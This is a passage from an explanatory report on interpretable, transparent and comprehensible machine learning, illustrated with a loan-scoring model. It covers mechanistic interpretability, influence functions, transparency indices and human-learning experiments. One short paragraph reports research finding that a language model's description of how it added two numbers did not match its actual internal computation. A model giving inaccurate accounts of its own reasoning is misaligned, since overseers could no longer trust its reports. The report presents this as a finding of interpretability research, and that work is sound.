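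Readable models look further behind in rankings than in measured error. *TabArena* (2025) gives each method an Elo rating, as in chess. After tuning, the explainable boosting machine, a popular additive model, scored 1,236, and LightGBM, which combines many decision trees, scored 1,450. By the usual Elo formula, the additive model would win only about 23% of their direct comparisons. Yet the best method on each dataset had on average 15% less error than the additive model and 9% less than LightGBM. *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (2026) describes how the benchmark's 51 datasets now serve to test pretrained networks such as TabPFN-2.6, which handle a new table without further training on it.

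A lender would also need to try more than one interpretable method before concluding that none is good enough. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 such methods on 216 datasets. For classification tasks, such as predicting default, it found no stable ranking of the methods, and a dataset's characteristics did not reliably predict which method would do best on it. The study did not test black-box models.

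This evidence supports Rudin's claim that making a model readable need not reduce its accuracy, but not the stronger claim that it never does. Rudin and colleagues would object that benchmarks use fixed datasets and so don't measure the gains from understanding a model and repairing its data. This objection is plausible, but it rests largely on experience with particular projects.

Rudin proposed two policies. The stronger would forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions wherever a readable model performs equally well. The weaker would only require organisations that introduce black boxes to report the accuracy of readable models on the same task. It seems easier to defend, since it would show how much accuracy a readable model loses in each case without assuming that the loss is zero.

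### Tasks that no readable formula can do

The argument changes for images, sound and text, where a single pixel or sound sample means little by itself. Rudin and colleagues accept that neural networks have the advantage for such data and that a short formula over pixels would make no sense, so they propose building partly readable networks. One such network identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training images, such as the head of a typical clay-colored sparrow, and adding up the similarities. Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the black-box networks they are based on. People can see which parts the network compares, but a deep network still computes the similarity, so the model is much less readable than a table of points.

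*Interpretable machine learning for genomics* replies to Rudin more generally that readable models cannot adequately capture many interesting real-world problems. It cites an argument by Watson and colleagues that doctors must use whatever technology leads to the best health outcomes on average, even if it is opaque. This argument conflicts with Rudin's position only where an opaque model is better in practice. Opaque models are clearly better for general-purpose language work, since nobody has built a model that people can read directly and that writes or translates comparably well.

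### Why readable models may still need explaining

A reader can see everything in a model and still misunderstand a decision. *No silver bullet* argues that there is no rigorous definition of an interpretable model, and that models called interpretable must themselves be explained. Rudin's three-rule list can illustrate the problem. Its first rule predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, and its third does so for anyone with more than three prior offences. The first rule applies to a 19-year-old man with five prior offences, so the list appears to give his age and sex as the reason. But his record is enough by itself, since a 50-year-old woman with the same record would get the same prediction. This is easy to miss because the rules apply in order.

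Leblanc (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, argues that the two approaches complement each other. A fitted model does not show everything, such as which training examples influenced it most. Leblanc illustrates this with Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets that look very different on a graph but produce almost the same regression line. Someone who has only the line cannot tell whether it summarises a steady trend or depends on one extreme point. Additional methods can supply this information, and a readable model makes their output easier to check.

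Rudin and colleagues disagree about the most popular of these methods, LIME and SHAP. They maintain that a readable model doesn't need them because it already shows which variables it uses and how. They are right that no approximation is necessary. But even with the formula, someone still had to choose a comparison for the refused applicant and work out that an income of 82.5 would lead to approval. Leblanc's case seems convincing in this limited sense, though he offers only arguments and calls for experiments to test them.

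### The umbrella use

Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, use the term for both readable models and explanation methods, and propose three standards. *Predictive accuracy* is how well the model fits the world. *Descriptive accuracy* is how well the interpretation captures what the model has learned, which is close to what this report calls faithfulness. *Relevancy* depends on the audience. Molnar and colleagues also include methods that work on any model, and Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics*, include tools that show how black boxes work.

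The broad use is practical because a risk manager who inherits a black box cannot wait for a replacement, and an overall summary of its behaviour is better than nothing. To measure how much such summaries preserve, Selbæk and Hammer turned each method's output into one curve per feature, added up the curves without further fitting, and checked how well the sum reproduced the black box on new data. SHAP curves accounted for about 80% of the variation in the model's predictions, and LIME curves for 54%. Rescaling the LIME curves raised their figure to 76%, so much of the shortfall was a matter of scale. The loan model's score is a sum of separate effects, so curves of this kind could reproduce it exactly.

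Rudin and colleagues object that calling both a readable model and a black box with SHAP plots "interpretable" obscures the choice between them. A lender, for example, may never ask whether it needed the black box. Even people who find the broad use convenient therefore have a good reason to specify which sense they mean.

### Mechanistic interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability is post hoc because it starts from a trained network. Unlike LIME, it aims to identify the steps between a model's inputs and outputs. Wetzel and colleagues similarly distinguish *mechanistic* interpretation, which concerns the mathematical operations inside a model, from *functional* interpretation, which concerns the overall relation of input to output.

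In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic applied this approach to the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it correctly completed with "Austin". They wanted to know whether the model first identified the state as Texas or associated Dallas directly with Austin.

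Individual neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a second network to reproduce the output of the layers in the first network that transform the information at each word position. The second network uses 30 million *features*, only a few of which are active at any time. Many correspond to something people can recognise, such as Texas or the idea of a capital city.

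For each text, the researchers replaced the original neurons with the features and added a correction for what the features missed. They then calculated how strongly each active feature contributed to later features and to the next word, removed the weak connections, and grouped related features by hand. The resulting graph had a path from Dallas to Texas, which combined with the features for "capital" to lead to Austin. It also had a more direct path from Dallas to Austin, so both hypotheses were partly right.

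The graph describes a substitute for the model, so the researchers tested the graph by intervening in the original model. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features from a similar text about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps produced "Atlanta" for Georgia and "Beijing" for China. This is good evidence that the model uses an internal representation of the state to find the capital. It does not show that the graph is complete, and forcing features to unusual strengths could produce behaviour that does not normally occur.

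Lindsey and colleagues report that the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the texts they tried, and that even their successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The method also uses the model's *attention patterns* without explaining how they arise. These patterns determine which earlier words the model draws on at each point.

Studying how a model operates can reveal things that the model's own account leaves out. When a language model added 36 and 59, researchers found one path that estimated the sum and another that worked out its last digit. When asked how it had reached 95, the model described the method taught in schools of adding the units and carrying the one.

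Understanding the model therefore means something different here than it does for a scoring table. Anyone with the table can calculate the result for every possible applicant, and that calculation is the model. The Dallas graph is a hypothesis about how a network handled one short text. Researchers labelled its parts and tested some of its connections by experiment. If a lender used a language model to assess loan files, a similar study of one refusal would give the risk manager an explanation of that refusal only.

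## Transparent machine learning: showing where a model's parameters came from

An auditor can read the loan model as easily as the risk manager can and still not know why a missed payment subtracts 0.8 points rather than 0.3. Transparent machine learning aims to make that question answerable. The definition by Roscher and colleagues requires the designer to describe and motivate both how training extracts the parameters and how the model generates outputs for new cases. Describing and motivating are separate demands, since a lender might know exactly which loans it left out of the training data but have no good reason for leaving them out.

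The definition mentions the designer and not the reader, so an approach can be transparent even if most people would not understand the designer's account.

### Model, design and algorithmic transparency

Roscher and colleagues distinguish three forms of transparency, and they think it unrealistic to expect any method to be completely transparent in all of them:

- *Model transparency*: someone can write down the structure of the model mathematically.
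- *Design transparency*: the designer had reasons for choosing the model's components.
- *Algorithmic transparency*: people can trace how the training algorithm reached this particular solution, and ideally reproduce it.

Their first example is kernel methods, which score a new case by comparing it with training cases. A *kernel* is a function that measures how similar two cases are, and the model is a weighted sum of kernels, so its structure is easy to write down. The choice of kernel is harder to justify. The common Gaussian kernel usually measures similarity by straight-line distance. In a loan file, this would combine a gap of 10 in income with a gap of 0.2 in the debt ratio, although the units aren't comparable. A distance measure based on knowledge of lending would make the design more transparent. In some kernel methods, the algorithm can also choose the kernel's settings by looking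 for those that make the training data most likely, so explaining the settings means explaining the algorithm rather than a design choice.

Training a kernel method often means solving a *convex* problem, whose error surface is shaped like a single bowl. It has one solution, so anyone who repeats the training will find it. Shortcuts such as stopping early make the result harder to trace.

Neural networks do worse on this last point. The usual training algorithm, stochastic gradient descent, is simple to describe. It repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error on a small batch of examples. However, designers often choose the batch size and the size of the adjustments by rule of thumb. The error surface also has many separate low points, so a second training run usually ends with different weights.

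A system can be transparent in only some respects. Roscher and colleagues describe a network that learned to track objects in videos without labelled examples. Its training penalised outputs that broke the laws of physics, a well-motivated choice. But its builders chose a standard network and training algorithm because these tend to perform well, and mathematicians could not explain why the network and algorithm worked on this problem. This pattern seems typical. Roscher and colleagues sort scientific uses of machine learning into 13 subgroups and mark 11 as transparent in design, but only two as transparent in algorithm.

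They treat interpretability and explainability as further layers. Interpretability means presenting properties of the trained model in terms people understand, and it always involves the data. Explainability also needs a person with a goal and some knowledge of the subject. On this view, LIME's list of weights for the refused applicant is only an interpretation. It becomes an explanation when someone who knows about lending relates it to what the applicant wants to know.

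The layers do not form a strict sequence. Roscher and colleagues require transparency for explaining a model, but they also include projects that explain the outputs of a black box. Tuia, Roscher and colleagues (2021) state in *Towards a Collective Agenda on AI for Earth Science Data Analysis* that interpretation does not absolutely require transparent weights, since methods such as LIME work from the inputs.

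### Lipton's three levels

Lipton (2018), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, also divides transparency into three parts, and Roscher and colleagues say their view is closely related to his. However, applying the two schemes to the same model gives different results.

| Form of transparency | What it requires | Loan model | Large neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model (Roscher) | Someone can write down the structure | Yes | Yes |
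| Design (Roscher) | The designer can justify the components | Depends on the lender's reasons | Usually in part |
| Algorithmic (Roscher) | People can trace how training reached the solution | Yes | In part |
| Simulatability (Lipton) | A person can work through the whole calculation in reasonable time | Yes | No |
| Decomposability (Lipton) | Every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning | Yes | No |
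| Algorithmic (Lipton) | People understand the training algorithm, for example well enough to prove that it reaches a unique solution | Yes | No |

Simulatability depends on how much a person can work through. The structure of the image classifier ResNet fits on a page, but nobody could carry out its calculations by hand. A long list of rules or a deep decision tree can also be too much to work through, so Lipton's doubts about linear models apply to rule lists and decision trees too.

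Unlike decomposability, which concerns what a model's finished parts mean, design transparency concerns why somebody chose them. A lender that picked income, debt ratio and missed payments because they were the first three columns in its database would have a decomposable model but a poorly motivated design. A reader who doesn't know why the designer included some facts and left out others can also easily misread the model's weights. In Lipton's example of a model that predicts the risk of flu, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or immune deficiency.

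Lipton also differs from Roscher and colleagues in treating transparency as one of two routes to interpretability, the other being post hoc explanation. Roscher and colleagues treat it as a separate property, so they could call an approach transparent but not interpretable, which would make little sense in Lipton's scheme.

Neither scheme covers whether the training data are correct. Roscher and colleagues say that transparency depends largely on the method, not on the specific data. A lender could therefore satisfy every row of the table with a model trained on faulty records, so an auditor also needs the history of the data.

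### The history of one weight

Suppose the weight of −0.8 on missed payments comes from data on 1,560 past borrowers who all had an income of about 82 and a debt ratio of 0.3.

| Missed payments | Repaid | Defaulted | Odds of repayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 200 | 800 / 200 = 4 |
| One | 360 | 200 | 360 / 200 = 1.8 |

In a logistic regression, the weight on a yes-or-no fact is the logarithm of the ratio between the two odds, if everything else is equal:

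weight = ln(1.8 / 4) = ln(0.45) ≈ −0.80

Suppose that 60 of the 200 defaults in the second row are clerical errors and those borrowers repaid in full. The correct figures are then 420 repaid and 140 defaulted, which gives odds of 3 and a weight of ln(3/4), or about −0.29. If the other weights stay the same, the refused applicant's score rises from −1.7 to −1.19 and the probability of repayment from 0.15 to 0.23, so the lender would still refuse. But for someone with an income of 60, a debt ratio of 0.3 and one missed payment, the probability would rise from 0.43 to 0.55, and the lender would approve the loan.

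Nobody could find this error by reading the model, because −0.8 is a plausible weight. The usual statistical checks would not help much either. The 95% confidence interval for the weight runs from about −1.03 to −0.57, which excludes the correct value. The interval accounts for chance in who borrowed, but not for errors in the records. Testing the model on other past loans could also miss the error if the same clerks recorded those loans.

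The history matters even when every record is correct. These borrowers earned about twice as much as the refused applicant. The formula treats a missed payment as equally predictive for someone with an income of 40, which may be right, but this group provides no evidence for it.

When a weight looks wrong, only its history can explain it. Lipton describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients as lower-risk if they also had asthma, probably because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. The weight described the records accurately, but a hospital that used it to decide who needed urgent care could have endangered asthmatic patients.

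### Influence functions

One way to trace a decision back to the data is to delete a training example, retrain the model and see what changes. For the loan model, a computer could do this for all 1,560 borrowers in seconds. For a large network, even a single retraining may be too expensive. *Influence functions*, a technique from robust statistics, estimate the result without retraining. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied them to modern machine learning with this formula:

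influence of z on the test case = −∇L(test case)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is a training example and L is the model's loss on a single case. The formula has three parts:

- ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss for the training example. It shows how strongly, and in which direction, the example pulls on the parameters.
- H, the *Hessian*, measures how sharply the average loss over all the training data curves around the current parameters. Where it curves steeply, the other examples resist the pull.
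- ∇L(test case) shows how much a change in the parameters matters for the decision in question.

Multiplying a training example's influence by −1/n, where n is the number of training examples, gives an estimate of how much the loss on the test case would change if the model were trained without that example. Later papers often reverse the sign. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), for instance, a positive score means that removing the example would make the model less confident in its prediction.

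The same method can estimate changes in a weight. It estimates that deleting one of the wrongly recorded defaults would move the weight on missed payments 0.0050 closer to zero. Retraining gives the same figure to four decimal places. Deleting a borrower who missed a payment but repaid would move the weight only 0.0028, in the other direction. The model already predicted that most of these borrowers would repay, so each repayment affects the weight less than a default does. Koh and Liang point out that outliers can dominate a model's parameters for this reason.

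The estimates get worse for larger changes. The estimates for correcting all 60 records add up to a shift of 0.47, but the actual shift is 0.51. An auditor who relied on them would expect a corrected weight of −0.33 instead of −0.29, which would be close enough to show that the errors in the records matter.

The derivation assumes that training has reached the lowest possible average loss, and that the loss is smooth and strictly convex. Logistic regression generally meets these conditions. Koh and Liang tested the method on a logistic regression that recognised handwritten digits. They took an image that the model had misclassified and retrained the model without each of the 500 most influential training images in turn. The method's estimates closely matched the actual changes. They also found that a training image of a 7 can lower the probability the model gives to the correct label for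 another 7, which a search for similar-looking images would not reveal.

### Why influence is harder to trace in large networks

The weight on missed payments came from comparing two groups of borrowers, but a weight in a large network has no such simple origin. Training starts from random weights and adjusts a huge number of them at every step, and each adjustment depends on the current batch of examples and on the other weights. The same data in a different order would usually produce different weights. A weight's position also means little, because swapping two units in a layer, together with their connections, doesn't change the network's outputs. Asking which data shaped a particular behaviour therefore makes more sense than asking which data produced a weight.

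Influence functions address the first of these questions, but neural networks violate the assumptions behind them. Calculating the Hessian exactly is also impractical, since the computation grows with the cube of the number of parameters. Koh and Liang argued that approximations are still useful. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) tested this on a range of networks and concluded that the method is fragile.

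Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, looked for the causes of the mismatch with retraining. Three of them account for most of it:

- The formula describes small changes from the trained weights, whereas a real retraining starts from scratch and may end up somewhere else.
- Practitioners add a *damping term* to make the calculation possible, which in effect penalises any solution far from the current weights.
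- Developers often stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, so some of the change after retraining merely reflects the extra training.

Bae and colleagues conclude that the estimates instead predict, fairly accurately, how the trained network would change if it were adjusted to drop one example while keeping its predictions as similar as possible. This is good enough for many purposes, such as finding mislabelled examples, but less satisfactory for an auditor who wants to know whether the lender would have refused someone if the records had been right from the start.

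Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, identify a limit that seems harder to remove. The paths of two training runs that differ in one example drift apart even when training involves no randomness, so influence estimates become less predictive as training goes on.

### Recent tests on language models

Researchers now apply approximate influence functions to language models, with mixed results. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several recent studies in which the estimates only weakly matched the actual effects of removing training examples or changing their weight.

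Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) report the most direct test of influence methods in *Under the Influence*. They picked grammatical patterns and facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, and trained one model on the full training data and another without the sentences containing those patterns and facts. They kept the test items that only the first model got right. For these items, there is good reason to think that the removed sentences made the difference. They then checked how many of those sentences appeared among the ten that an influence method ranked highest.

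For one grammatical pattern ("There are few cars"), up to 86% of the top ten sentences contained it. For another ("The boy hurt himself"), at most about 30% did, while a simple keyword search scored 100%. Facts were harder, with at most 35% of the top ten sentences mentioning both halves of the fact, and only 26% in models trained on Wikipedia. Many of the other sentences were still relevant in some way. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "The boy hurt himself".

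The experiment also showed how widely the sources of a network's answers can be spread across its training data. Removing the sentences that supported the Wikipedia facts lowered the model's accuracy on those facts by only about three percentage points, from 20.5%. Some answers improved, apparently because the removal had weakened a competing answer.

These were small models, and Sindlinger and colleagues trained each only once. They report similar difficulties in earlier work on models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, where documents supporting a fact ranked in the top 500 in only 30–55% of cases. Checking the estimates takes a lot of computation even at a small scale. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), another study of grammar in language models, used about 5,700 GPU hours to validate its results by retraining.

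Influence functions can help us decide where to look in the data, but we would not rely on them alone to assign blame or payment for a particular output. Different methods can also give different answers, and *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim about the data.

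### Datasheets and model cards

Much of what an auditor wants to know has to be documented separately, because neither the model nor the data contains it. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed *datasheets* for datasets in 2018. A datasheet records why and how people collected the data, whom the data describe, where the labels came from and which uses are suitable. *Model cards*, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed soon afterwards, describe a trained model's intended uses, its training and test data, and its performance, including how well it works for different groups of people.

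A datasheet for the loan records might state that clerks entered defaults by hand and that nobody compared the entries with bank statements. The auditor would then know where to look for the 60 errors, although the datasheet would not identify them. A model card might not help with this problem, because if the test data contained the same errors, the card would show a reassuring accuracy figure.

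AI companies regularly publish model cards for new models, and Free Systems' *Model Cards* has turned a collection of them into trading cards that people can compare. But *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that companies' model cards and technical reports generally omitted basic information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture. Six of the 13 companies assessed, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for this information.

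### What companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies that build *foundation models*, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. It awards one point for each of 100 types of disclosure, from the sources of training data to policies on acceptable use.

| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
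| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

Wan and colleagues interpret the 2025 result as a decline. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks from the averages, because they made the criteria stricter, kept only nine of the 100 unchanged and scored some companies for the first time. But some of the decline is real. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computation and energy its training used, but in 2025 it did not.

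The differences between companies are probably more informative. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The index gives 34 of its points for what goes into a model, such as data, computing power and training code, which is the part closest to the auditor's request. IBM earned all 34. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI earned at most three each, and Midjourney and Mistral earned none.

Training data was the most opaque topic. On average, companies earned 15% of the points for describing data properties such as size and mix of languages, and eight of the 13 earned nothing. Only IBM named its sources of licensed data. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to measure performance, so outsiders cannot tell how much of a high score reflects memorised answers.

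Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their data, and that companies may regard their computing resources as a competitive advantage. They add that these pressures cannot fully explain why companies withhold information, since IBM disclosed everything in this category. This shows that a commercial developer can disclose fully. It is weaker evidence about how much disclosure would harm a company like OpenAI, because IBM sells mainly to businesses, as do all of the index's top three scorers.

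The index covers flagship models from 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, which newer models have since replaced. It measures whether companies disclose information, not whether their practices are good, so a company could earn a point for describing a badly collected dataset. Some laws now require certain disclosures about training data, which may raise future scores.

### Releasing weights, data and training code

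People often call a model "open" when its developer lets anyone download the weights. This discloses a substantial amount, but little of the history that an auditor needs. For the loan model, the differences would be as follows.

| The lender releases | The auditor can |
|---|---|
| The weights | Score any applicant, calculate counterfactuals and spot odd-looking weights |
| The weights and the training data | Also compare the records with bank statements and find the 60 errors |
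| The weights, the data and the training code | Also correct the errors, retrain the model and see which decisions change |

Five of the companies in the 2025 index released the weights of their flagship models: AI21 Labs, Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM and Meta. Only IBM also released code that lets others train the model. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own summary, reports that companies with open weights were more transparent on average, but DeepSeek scored only 32 and Alibaba 26.

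Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that all 16 of the notable open releases it examined still lacked the account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Some other releases are more complete. Mozilla mentions a public consortium in Switzerland that trained a national model and released its weights, data and training code.

Even with a complete release, few auditors could afford to retrain a large model, and a second run might not give the same weights. A lender also has a good reason not to publish its training data, because doing so would expose the finances of past borrowers. It could instead give the auditor confidential access to the records and the code. That would be enough to find and correct the 60 errors, but the refused applicant would have to trust the auditor's findings without being able to check them.

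## Comprehensible machine learning: a test of human learning and a framework

The trainee loan officer wants to learn the loan model's pattern well enough to judge the next file without a computer. An auditor with the lender's records and training code could trace every weight in the model, but this would not help the trainee. The term "comprehensible machine learning" best fits the trainee's goal, but it has two main meanings. In the older one, a learned result is comprehensible if people can understand it and use it themselves, which researchers can test by experiment. In the newer one, *comprehensible AI* is a framework that contains both interpretable machine learning (IML) and explainable AI (XAI).

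### Michalski's postulate and Michie's criteria

Ryszard Michalski published his *comprehensibility postulate* in 1983. As Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) summarise it in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, a learning program's output should resemble a human expert's in structure and meaning and come in "chunks" that people can understand.

The loan formula does badly by this standard. Few loan officers would write "−3.0 × debt ratio", and a score of −1.7 means nothing to a trainee. But the same rule has a more natural form. The score reaches zero exactly when the applicant's income reaches a certain level:

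required income = 25 + 75 × debt ratio + 20 × missed payments

The refused applicant needs 25 + 37.5 + 20 = 82.5 and earns 40. This version doesn't give a probability, but it leads to the same decision in every case, and a trainee could memorise it.

Michalski's postulate concerns the form of a result, so a programmer could claim to meet it without showing the result to anybody. Donald Michie proposed a more demanding standard in 1988, with three levels:

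- *Weak* machine learning: the system predicts better as it gets more data.
- *Strong* machine learning: it also states what it has learned in symbolic form, for example as rules.
- *Ultra-strong* machine learning: it also teaches what it has learned to a person, who then performs better than someone who has studied only the training data.

Most modern systems meet the weak criterion. The loan model arguably meets the strong one too, since the lender can write it out in a line. Whether it meets the ultra-strong criterion depends on whether trainees who study the formula then perform better than those who study only past loan files. The comparison is needed because a trainee who improves after a week with the formula might have improved just as much after a week with the files.

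Besold and Uckelman word the ultra-strong criterion slightly differently, as an improvement in "joint performance". Joint performance could improve because a trainee has learned when to trust the computer. The lender would benefit, but the trainee might be no better at judging a file alone.

Michie's criteria have recently attracted interest for AI systems that do scientific research. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that ultra-strong learning should be a central objective, because a discovery that a machine can explain to scientists is probably more than an uninterpretable correlation. But successful teaching does not prove the discovery is correct, since people can also learn a false rule well.

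### How Muggleton and colleagues measured comprehensibility

For decades nobody had a test for the ultra-strong criterion. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, based one on the reading tests that schools give to children, in which a pupil reads a text and then answers questions about it. They define the comprehensibility of a set of rules as the average accuracy with which people classify new cases after studying the rules briefly and without looking at them again. They define a matching figure for people who have studied only the examples. Later papers call the difference the *explanatory effect*:

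explanatory effect = accuracy after studying the machine's rules − accuracy after studying only the examples

A system can count as ultra-strong only if the effect is positive. The result depends on who takes the test, so the loan formula might be comprehensible to statisticians but not to trainees.

Muggleton and colleagues worked with *inductive logic programming*, a kind of machine learning that produces logical rules from examples and background facts. In a preliminary experiment, 78 students who knew the programming language Prolog were given rules that defined four family relations without naming them, and answered seven questions about each relation. Students who named a relation correctly scored higher. They averaged 6.6 out of 7 for "grandparent", compared with 5.0 for those who gave a wrong name, and 5.8 for "ancestor", compared with 3.1. Recognising the relation may have helped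 them, or students who were good with such rules may have done better at both naming the relations and answering the questions.

Adding "parent" as an intermediate concept shortens the definition of a great-grandparent from eight rules to three. This brought only a marginal improvement, and only in the most difficult version of the task. Shorter rules are therefore not always much easier to understand.

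The main experiment tested the ultra-strong criterion on 43 students with a good background in Prolog and logic. The researchers disguised "grandparent" as a property in an invented branch of chemistry, so that the students could not rely on what they knew about families. A system called Metagol learned the correct rules from a few positive and negative examples. Of the 22 students who had to find the rules themselves, 13 tried to write them down and only one succeeded. The scores below exclude that student.

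| Students | What they had seen | Average score out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 21 who began with the examples, first test | Examples only | 1.76 |
| The same 21, second test | Examples, then Metagol's rules | 5.24 |
| Another 21 | Metagol's rules from the start | 4.33 |

The rise from 1.76 to 5.24 may partly reflect practice, since the same students took both tests. Comparing the two groups avoids this problem, and the difference is still large. Leaving out the successful student has little effect, because including them would raise 1.76 only to about 2.0.

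It is less clear that the students learned the rules well enough to use them from memory. In the preliminary experiment, the rules appeared again alongside the questions, and Muggleton and colleagues do not mention hiding them in the main one. The students may therefore have applied rules they could still see, whereas the trainee would have to remember them. The experiment is still good evidence that some concepts are very hard for people to discover but fairly easy to apply once somebody states them.

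### Explanations that help and explanations that harm

Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, found that a machine's rules can also make people perform worse. They first tried to teach noughts and crosses, with no consistent effect, partly because the adult participants already played it well. They then disguised it as the Island Game, in which nine territories lie on three islands and a player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The possible moves and wins correspond exactly to those in noughts and crosses.

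A learning system produced rules for positions that a player can win in one, two or three moves. The two-move rule is to choose a move that gives you two *pairs* and leaves your opponent with none. A pair is two of the three territories needed to win, with the third still free. The three-move rule builds on the two-move rule and takes seven *clauses*, or separate logical statements, to write in full.

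The main analysis covered 58 people, recruited through a crowdsourcing website, whose initial scores were neither very high nor very low. They chose moves in 15 positions, practised on nine more, and then took a second test of 15 positions. During practice, all of them found out which of two moves was right. Half of them also saw text and pictures that explained the moves using the machine's rules.

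| Moves needed to win | Result |
|---|---|
| One | The explanations made no observable difference |
| Two | People with explanations did better than those without (p = 0.028) |
| Three | People with explanations got worse (p = 0.005) |

The p-values give the probability of a difference at least this large if the explanations had no effect.

Ai and colleagues explain the pattern with a *cognitive window* with two limits. They expect an explanation to do harm if learning it means searching through more possible rules than a person can handle, and to bring no benefit if applying the rule takes at least as much mental effort as solving the problem without it. One-move wins fall outside the window because the rule saves no effort when a player can simply look for the winning territory. For three-move wins, the rule is too complicated, and people who remember only part of it make mistakes.

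They calculate the number of possible rules as follows:

number of possible rules = mⁿ × p^((1 + j)n)

Here n is the number of clauses, m is the number of patterns that a clause can follow, p is the number of basic concepts, and j is the largest number of conditions in a clause. In the Island Game, m is 4 and both p and j are 2, so each extra clause multiplies the number of possible rules by 32. Two clauses allow about 1,000 rules, four about a million, and seven about 34 billion.

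The researchers concluded from the participants' written descriptions of their strategies that the crowd workers could manage about two clauses and the students about four. The seven-clause rule exceeds both limits. However, the limits come from the same experiment as the results they explain, so the window did not predict where the harm would start. The student group was also too small to confirm the pattern, with two students learning alone and seven with explanations. The evidence of harm therefore rests mainly on 29 people and one complicated rule.

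If the cognitive window is roughly right, the loan trainee might benefit from the required-income rule, which is one line long and easier to apply than the original formula. A long list of rules approximating a neural network could do harm, because the trainee might remember half of it and apply that half confidently.

### Teaching order and explanations from language models

One way to teach a complicated rule is to break it up and start with the easy parts. In 2022, Ai and colleagues tested this by having people sort fruit by weight on a balance that compared two pieces at a time. Some people learned to merge two sorted rows into one, a step in an efficient sorting method, before learning to sort. Others learned to sort first. In each case, half also saw explanations of merging that came from machine-learned rules. The analysis covered 79 people in four groups.

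People who learned merging first sorted significantly better, measured by how closely their order matched the correct one. The explanations had no significant effect on merging or sorting scores. The benefit of learning merging first is less certain than it looks, because everyone took the sorting test last. Those who learned merging first had just practised sorting, while the others had worked on merging since learning to sort. The researchers acknowledge that such effects are hard to rule out.

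They also compared people's moves with known sorting algorithms. Among the 20 people who learned merging first and saw explanations, the number who used something like quicksort, an efficient algorithm, rose from 7 during practice to 13 in the test. Ai and colleagues interpret this as a sign that explanations encourage better strategies. But in the group that learned sorting first and saw no explanations, many people switched to insertion sort, a simpler method. Their answers using it averaged 0.88, compared with 0.83 for the quicksort answers, so it is hard to conclude that the explanations helped much.

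In these experiments, experts had to write a template to turn the rules for each task into readable explanations. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) tried to automate this step with language models. Some models translated the learned rules into plain English, another combined the translations into one explanation, and others graded the results. Human experts checked the best-rated explanations for errors before using them.

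The task was to find a single fault in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. The best first test splits the possible faults in half. With eight possible faults, a test that splits them four and four yields 1 bit of information, while one that separates a single fault from the other seven yields about 0.54. After training on circuits, participants also looked for blockages in water pipes and numbers in an ordered list, two tasks that require the same strategy.

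Of the 144 people in the analysis, 40 learned without explanations, 62 with explanations from the language models, and 42 with short explanations written by experts. The three groups did not differ significantly on any of the tasks. A further analysis covered only the 56 people who had done well on their first problem. In this subgroup, the expert-written explanations led to better results on circuits than the other two conditions, while the language models' explanations were no better than none. This finding is tentative because it depends on a subgroup defined by a single problem.

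The language models that graded the explanations rated the automated ones above the experts' templates from earlier studies, even though people had learned from some of those templates. The models appear to have given higher grades for detail and structure, which may have made the explanations harder to learn from. Newer models might write better explanations than the ones in this study, such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But a lender would still have to test its trainees to find out whether they had learned anything.

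The four studies show that machine-learned rules can teach people something, but not that they usually do. The clearest success involved a short set of rules for a concept that people could hardly find by themselves. Stephen Muggleton and Ute Schmid co-authored all four papers, so tests by other research groups would be valuable.

The tasks were also artificial, and their rules were always correct. In lending, a trainee could learn the model perfectly and still make poor decisions if the model is wrong. The required-income rule adds 20 for each missed payment because of the weight of −0.8. If 60 of the recorded defaults were clerical errors, as in the previous section's example, the corrected weight would add only about 7. A good test would compare the trainee's judgements with what borrowers did, not with the model's decisions.

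### Systems that emit symbols

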